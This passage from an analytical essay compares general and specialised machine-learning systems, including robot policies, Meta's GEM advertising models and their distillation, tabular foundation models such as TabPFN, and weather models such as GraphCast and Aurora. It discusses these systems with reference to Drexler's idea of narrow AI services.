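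| In the general training data, simulation | Usual | 16 | 3 |
| In the general training data, simulation | Changed | 16 | 10 |
| New and simple, simulation | Usual | 3 | 2 |
| New and simple, simulation | Changed | 3 | 3 |
| New and complex, real robots | Usual | 5 | 2 |
| New and complex, simulation | Usual | 5 | 3 |
| New and complex, simulation | Changed | 5 | 1 |

The fine-tuned model did better in every group of tasks when the results within each group were combined. On familiar simulated tasks, it did better much more often when conditions changed, which suggests that broad training mainly made it less sensitive to such changes. Few attempts at the complex tasks, such as slicing an apple or fitting a bicycle's brake rotor, succeeded completely, but the fine-tuned model finished clearly more steps on four of the five complex tasks in each setting.

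The pretrained network also needed fewer demonstrations. On the complex simulated tasks, it needed less than 30% of a task's data to match a network trained from scratch on all of it. On the real task of setting a breakfast table, it beat the network trained from scratch with 15% of the data. These figures exclude the 1,700 hours of general training, so, as with language models, the approach is worthwhile when many tasks use the same general training.

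Without fine-tuning, the general model did much worse. In eight comparisons on real robots, it was clearly worse than the single-task network three times and never clearly better. The researchers later found an error in how they had scaled its training data, which may have contributed. The fine-tuned model also had failures. In 89 of 200 attempts to turn a cup upside down in simulation, the robot never left its starting position. The researchers tested only one trained copy of each model, so luck in training may explain some of the results.

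Unlike Gato and RT-2, the institute's model produces actions by starting with random numbers and refining them over several steps into a short series of movements, a method also used to generate pictures. Robot developers have largely adopted the Transformer, but they still disagree about how a model should produce actions.

### Generalists that trail their specialists

More recent experiments confirm that broad training can be worthwhile even when the generalist is slightly worse. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared one robot model given further practice on all 16 tasks with specialists trained separately for each task. The specialists did slightly better on average, but for a similar improvement the 16 separate runs combined needed 2.9 times as many training steps as the single run. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric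 Observation Canonicalization* (2026), one drone controller that worked with many camera arrangements had a success rate 2% below that of controllers trained for a single arrangement.

Results with a robotic hand were much less favorable. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) describes ten specialists, each trained by reinforcement learning to handle one object, which succeeded about 94% of the time on average. A single network trained on all ten objects for the same total number of updates succeeded only 56% of the time by the end of training. The researchers did better by training a generalist on the specialists' successful attempts, much as DeepMind had done with Gato, and it reached 68.3%. That figure is not directly comparable with 94%, because the specialists had exact information about the object that a working robot would lack. The network that reached 56% had the same kind of information as the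 specialists, so its result is better evidence that the ten objects interfered with one another during training.

These experiments leave little doubt that one architecture can serve very different tasks, and that one set of weights can perform hundreds of them well enough to be useful. Whether joint training improves results appears to depend on the circumstances. It helps most when the new task has little data of its own, the model is large enough, and the developer fine-tunes it afterwards. Under those conditions, the best performer is a general model fine-tuned for a specific task, as was often the case in translation.

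### Robots in paid work

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) announces a model that would go further. The company says the model performs a wide range of delicate tasks as well as fine-tuned specialists do and shows the first signs of recombining skills, for example by getting a new robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. If outside tests confirm these claims, the case for fine-tuning will be weaker. Google has taken a related approach with Gemini Robotics, which adapts its general Gemini model to output actions. In the September 2025 version, a second model plans the work and passes the steps to the model that moves the robot, a division of labor one would expect under CAIS.

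Independent results are less encouraging. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested current general models on simulated tasks that people could complete by remote control, and found the models far from reliable. π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, was among the best performers. The models had particular trouble with precise movements, remembering earlier events and open-ended tasks.

A company that buys such a model also has to make it work on its own machines. Domae, Shirai and colleagues surveyed this work in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026). An instruction such as "lift the cup" applies to any robot, but a hand with a different number of fingers may need another grip. Engineers have to match the model's outputs to the robot's controls, adjust how hard the robot presses on things, and make sure it can stop safely and recover from a mistake. Domae and colleagues sorted 21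 groups of methods by where the main work remained and placed none under safety and recovery. They take this to mean that safety and recovery are not yet a central subject of research, though their sorting involved a good deal of judgment.

Most robots in commercial use still do a narrow job in a place arranged for it. Factory robots that weld or paint usually repeat movements that engineers programmed for one production line. Reliability is a large part of the reason. A robot that handles one part a minute and succeeds 95% of the time fails about three times an hour, and each failure may stop the line. The ability to do other tasks also adds nothing when the part and its position never change.

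In February 2026 Physical Intelligence wrote that robot builders lacked the ready-made models that software developers take for granted. That October it began a trial service in which customers upload their own data, fine-tune the company's models and control their robots through its computers. The company is selling the approach that did best in Toyota's trials. Customers who often change what their robots do have the most reason to try it, because they would otherwise have to program or train a robot again for each new job.

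## Meta's advertising models and the machine learning that stayed narrow

Banks use software to score card payments for fraud, shops use it to forecast sales, and social networks use it to choose which advertisement each person sees. Many of these programs learned one job from data and can't hold a conversation. They are the closest thing in wide use to the separate, task-focused services that Drexler described in 2019. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a useful example because it has published a good deal about how its advertising models work.

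### What an advertising model predicts

When someone opens Instagram, Meta has tens of millions of ads it could show. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs*, a retrieval system called Andromeda first narrows these to a shortlist, and a larger ranking model then chooses which one to show. Meta says it scores more than a billion ads per second.

For each ad, a ranking model estimates the probability that this person will do something the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad or buy the product. Advertisers call the second kind of result a conversion. In a simplified auction, the winner is the ad with the highest

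value = bid × P(action | person, ad, situation)

Suppose two advertisers are competing to show an ad to the same person. One bids $20 for a sale, and the model estimates a 0.10% chance that the person will buy. The other bids $5, and the model estimates a 0.50% chance. Multiplying each bid by its probability makes the ads worth 2 cents and 2.5 cents, so the second wins. An error of 0.03 percentage points could change the result, because at 0.13% the first ad would be worth 2.6 cents and would win.

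Meta's engineers measure accuracy with normalized entropy. Let L be the average of −log(q), where q is the probability a model gave to what each person really did. Then

NE = L(model) / L(average)

where "average" is a model that gives everyone the same overall rate. An NE of 1 means the model does no better than that, and lower values are better.

The data behind these predictions include people's age and location, the ads and posts they viewed or clicked on, and the format and content of each ad (Meta, 2025). Clicks and purchases are rare, so most records show someone ignoring an ad. Much of the input consists of identification numbers for things like ads and advertisers. The model stores a vector for each number in a large table and learns the vector from how people have responded. Training a language model on web pages does not expose it to these numbers or the behavior connected with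 them.

### Why a chatbot is a poor fit

People will wait several seconds for a chatbot, but one of Meta's largest ranking models has only about a tenth of a second to respond (Meta, 2026), and the system has to compare many ads in that time. At an early stage of selection, the advertising system described in *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) evaluates 1,500 candidates for each ad it shows.

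Cost is a problem too. Suppose a language model processed 10,000 tokens of a person's history separately for each of 1,500 ads. At 10 cents per million tokens, choosing one ad would cost $1.50. If advertisers pay $10 for every thousand showings, each showing earns one cent. Processing the history once and reusing the result for every ad would cut the cost to a tenth of a cent, plus the cost of processing the ads.

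Meta uses this kind of shortcut in its own models. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a design in which a large model processes each person's history in advance and stores a compact summary. When the person opens the app, a lighter model combines the summary with recent activity and the available ads. Meta can enlarge the first model without making anyone wait.

Advertising models also need frequent updates, because new ads appear constantly and people's interests change. The 2024 system exports new parameters every 20 minutes. These services are as specialized as Drexler imagined, but they keep changing, whereas he expected frozen versions.

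### GEM and the models it teaches

Meta used to train separate systems for different apps and predictions. Since 2023 it has merged many of them, reducing the total by about 100, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. In 2025 it introduced the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, a foundation model for advertising.

Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) says GEM has trillions of parameters in its tables of vectors and billions in the network that combines them. It trains on several thousand processors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it the industry's largest foundation model for recommendations in *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)*. However, Rijo (2026) points out in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* that they give neither a parameter count nor a comparison with named rivals.

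GEM borrows ideas from language models, including the attention mechanism that Transformers use to relate one part of a sequence to another. But Meta found that software for training language models did not transfer directly. People's histories range from hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens, and padding the short ones with blanks to equal length could waste up to half the computation. Predictions of clicks and purchases are also sensitive to rounding, so engineers must be careful when using less precise arithmetic to save time. The Transformer has spread widely despite Drexler's doubts about a single architecture, but Meta's engineers still had to redesign much of it for advertising.

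GEM trains hundreds of smaller models, and those models choose the ads. It trains some of them directly and others through intermediate models for a particular part of the business. *LoopFM* (Zheng, Jiang et al., 2026) describes these serving models as having millions of parameters. Each learns from what people did and, through distillation, from the large model's predictions. The predictions help because the outcomes contain so little information. Two people who ignored the same ad look identical in the records, but the large model may have given one of them a 0.1% chance of clicking and the other 2%. Its predictions can be out of date, so Meta adds a small component that corrects them using the latest outcomes.

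A single probability still conveys only a small part of what a very large model has learned. Zheng and colleagues measure the loss with a transfer ratio:

TR = (improvement in the serving model) / (improvement in the large model)

If a new version of the large model lowers its NE by 1% and the serving model's NE then falls by 0.3%, the ratio is 30%. They found that the ratio kept falling as the large models grew.

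Their remedy is to also pass on some of the large model's internal vectors. For each person, the system might store compressed vectors from the 200 most recent events of the past 30 days and give them to the serving model as extra input. The large model computes these vectors in advance, so it doesn't have to run when the person opens the app. Zheng and colleagues report that this roughly doubled the transfer ratio, and that two later launches raised conversions by 1.03% and 1.22%. Their analysis also shows that if the compression loses too much information, a serving model can get worse when the large model improves.

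Other companies use similar arrangements. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, used teacher models with up to 24 billion parameters, not counting their embedding tables, and the smaller student models kept more than 60% of the teachers' gain in the best case, according to *Rec-Distill* (2026). *LFM4Ads* (2025) describes training a large model on varied data and passing its knowledge to smaller ones as a general response to limits on time and computing power.

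Like developers in translation, finance and robotics, Meta built specialized services on a shared base, but GEM is general only within advertising. A serving model returns a probability, and that task has not required it to learn chemistry or programming. Drexler's claim that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent" is much more plausible for these models than for a translator made from Gemini.

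A system that can do only its assigned job can still do harm by doing it. A model that accurately predicts who will click may direct a gambling ad to someone with a gambling problem. Removing unneeded skills would not prevent this, so the owner has to change what the system optimizes for or which ads it is allowed to show.

### The gains Meta reports

The table lists the main figures Meta itself has published for GEM's effect on its business. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*, and those for the end of 2025 come from Meta's *2026* (2026).

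| Period | Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | GEM's launch | 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more on Facebook Feed |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Twice as many processors for training, and longer user histories | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook, over 1% more conversions on Instagram |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Data from different apps combined in one model | 1.7% more conversions in off-site campaigns, 9.6% more in-app conversions |
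| Announced in October 2026 | GEM as a whole | 18.9% more conversions, 12% higher click-through rate |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Rijo notes that Meta's engineers do not say what they compared GEM with, over what period, or whether they ran a controlled experiment. AdExchanger describes the gain as roughly 19% since last year but does not explain how it was measured. Meta's engineers also list gains of between 1.6% and 5.8% for "targeted users", without defining the term or explaining how these gains relate to the larger figure.

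In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from Meta's apps was 26% higher than a year earlier, and nearly all of it came from ads. The number of ads shown rose by 10%, so revenue per ad rose by about 15%. Better predictions could explain some of this, but so could a stronger economy or more competition among advertisers.

Even small gains are valuable at Meta's size. Meta earned $63.1 billion from advertising that quarter, so if 1% more conversions brought in 1% more revenue, the improvement would be worth about $630 million a quarter. By comparison, BloombergGPT's training run cost less than $3 million. Meta can afford to build its own foundation model for a single kind of prediction, but most companies cannot.

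### Predictions from tables

Many other companies have data in tables, with a row for each customer and columns for things like income, age and missed payments. For years the standard way to make predictions from such data has been gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree asks a series of simple questions, such as whether income is above $40,000, and gives a number at the end. The method adds many small trees together, each trained to correct the errors that remain:

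Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x)

where x is a row of the table, Fₘ is the prediction after m trees, hₘ is the newest tree and η controls how much it counts. Training often takes minutes or less on an ordinary computer.

TabPFN, a pretrained alternative, is a Transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the rows with known answers and predicts the missing answers without changing its weights, much as a language model learns from examples in a prompt. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann and colleagues reported that on classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest other methods that had been tuned for four hours.

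Erickson and colleagues made a broader comparison in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from more than a thousand. Boosted trees remained strong competitors. Pretrained models did best on the smaller datasets, and other neural networks caught up with the trees when the researchers allowed more time for tuning and combined several versions of each network.

The balance has since moved further towards pretraining. In November 2025 Prior Labs released TabPFN 2.5, for tables of up to 50,000 rows. It reported that the new model beat XGBoost, a popular tree method, on every small and medium-sized classification dataset in the benchmark and on 87% of the larger ones. XGBoost was using its default settings, which made it easier to beat, but Prior Labs said its model also beat tuned tree methods overall.

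The company also supplies software that converts TabPFN into a small network or a set of trees, which can answer much faster. So a general model can produce the kind of narrow system it was expected to replace. However, TabPFN is general only across tables, so it can work with a table of loans or blood tests but can't read a loan agreement.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is one job that poorly suits a system that writes text. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind speed at different heights, at each of about a million points around the world. One step covers six hours and produces about 236 million numbers, so a ten-day forecast contains about 9.4 billion. A language model writing 100 tokens a second would take about three years to write out that forecast, even if each number needed only one token.

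GraphCast produces a global weather forecast in under a minute on a single processor. It has about 37 million parameters and learned from 39 years of weather records. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam and colleagues reported that it was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that forecast, began operating its own machine-learning model alongside it in February 2025. These models still start from an estimate of the current weather made with conventional methods.

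Forecasters have begun to build shared models too. Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. Its developers then fine-tuned it separately to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. These environmental services share a base model that has no connection with the large language models. A language model could still request a forecast from Aurora and explain it to a farmer, which would divide the labor much as Drexler described.

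### How much runs on general models

There appears to be no reliable count of how many machine-learning systems in use are built on general models. Business surveys usually record whether a company uses AI, or generative AI, in at least one part of its work, so a company that gives its staff a chatbot can be counted the same as one that uses a language model for every decision. They also miss older systems that nobody in the company thinks of as AI.

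Whether narrow systems or language models dominate depends on what one counts. At a billion ads per second, Meta would make more than 86 trillion predictions a day, so narrow systems would overwhelmingly dominate a count of individual predictions. A count of products launched in the past year would probably favor language models. Neither count would measure how much people depend on each kind of system.

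The clearest evidence comes from Meta. In March 2026 its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said language models were "not a big part of the work in core ranking and recommendations", as Digiday's *‘Not a big part of the work’* reports. The remark is more credible because Meta had a strong incentive to emphasize its use of language models to investors. But it describes only one company, which has huge amounts of its own data, and a small retailer may well have chosen to rely on language models.

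Meta's position also changed quickly. By October it had introduced GenRecs, which uses language models to read an ad's text and images and describe the product by features such as brand, color and style. This helps with new ads, which have no click history to learn from. A second, smaller model with a similar design suggests ads a person may like, and Meta adds these to the suggestions from its older retrieval system. AdExchanger reports that the new recommender raised conversions by nearly 2% in the groups it targeted on Facebook.

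### Which barriers are falling

Private data gives narrow systems less of an advantage over general models than it used to, because a company can supply a language model with records that may not have been in its training data. *Scaling Down, Serving Fast* (2025) describes a recommendation system built on a language model with more than 100 billion parameters that received information about people and products as text. Its developers distilled it into models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to make it fast enough to use. Supplying data as text works best when words capture most of the relevant information, and less well when the useful signal is a long series of clicks on numbered items.

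Speed and cost are also becoming less of a limit on model size. Since late 2025, Meta has used a ranking model with around a trillion parameters to choose ads on Instagram directly, rather than using it to train a smaller model that chooses them. Meta reports that the model raised conversions by 3% and click-through rates by 5% for targeted users. But it still only predicts how people will respond to ads. Faster hardware and better engineering have made it practical to run a much larger specialized model, which may be harder for a general model to replace.

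Pretraining also works well on numerical data, as TabPFN, GraphCast and Aurora show, so developers no longer have to build every model for such data from scratch. But these models learned from tables or weather records and would be little use as a base for a chatbot.

Regulation has changed less. US lenders have to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, which is easier with a model that uses a few dozen known inputs. In Europe, GEM would probably not be subject to the duties on general-purpose models, however much computation Meta used, because it does not generate language, images or video.

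Ease of testing may be the most durable advantage. Meta can show ads chosen by the old model to one group of people and ads chosen by the new model to another, then count the purchases. If purchases follow a fraction p of the ads and the company wants to detect a change of d, each group needs to see roughly

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

ads. To detect a rise from 1.00% to 1.01%, that is about 16 million ads in each group, which is a small experiment for Meta. Every prediction also comes with an outcome that the company can check within days. A general assistant may draft a letter in one conversation and give medical advice in the next, and no single count would show whether a new version was better at both.
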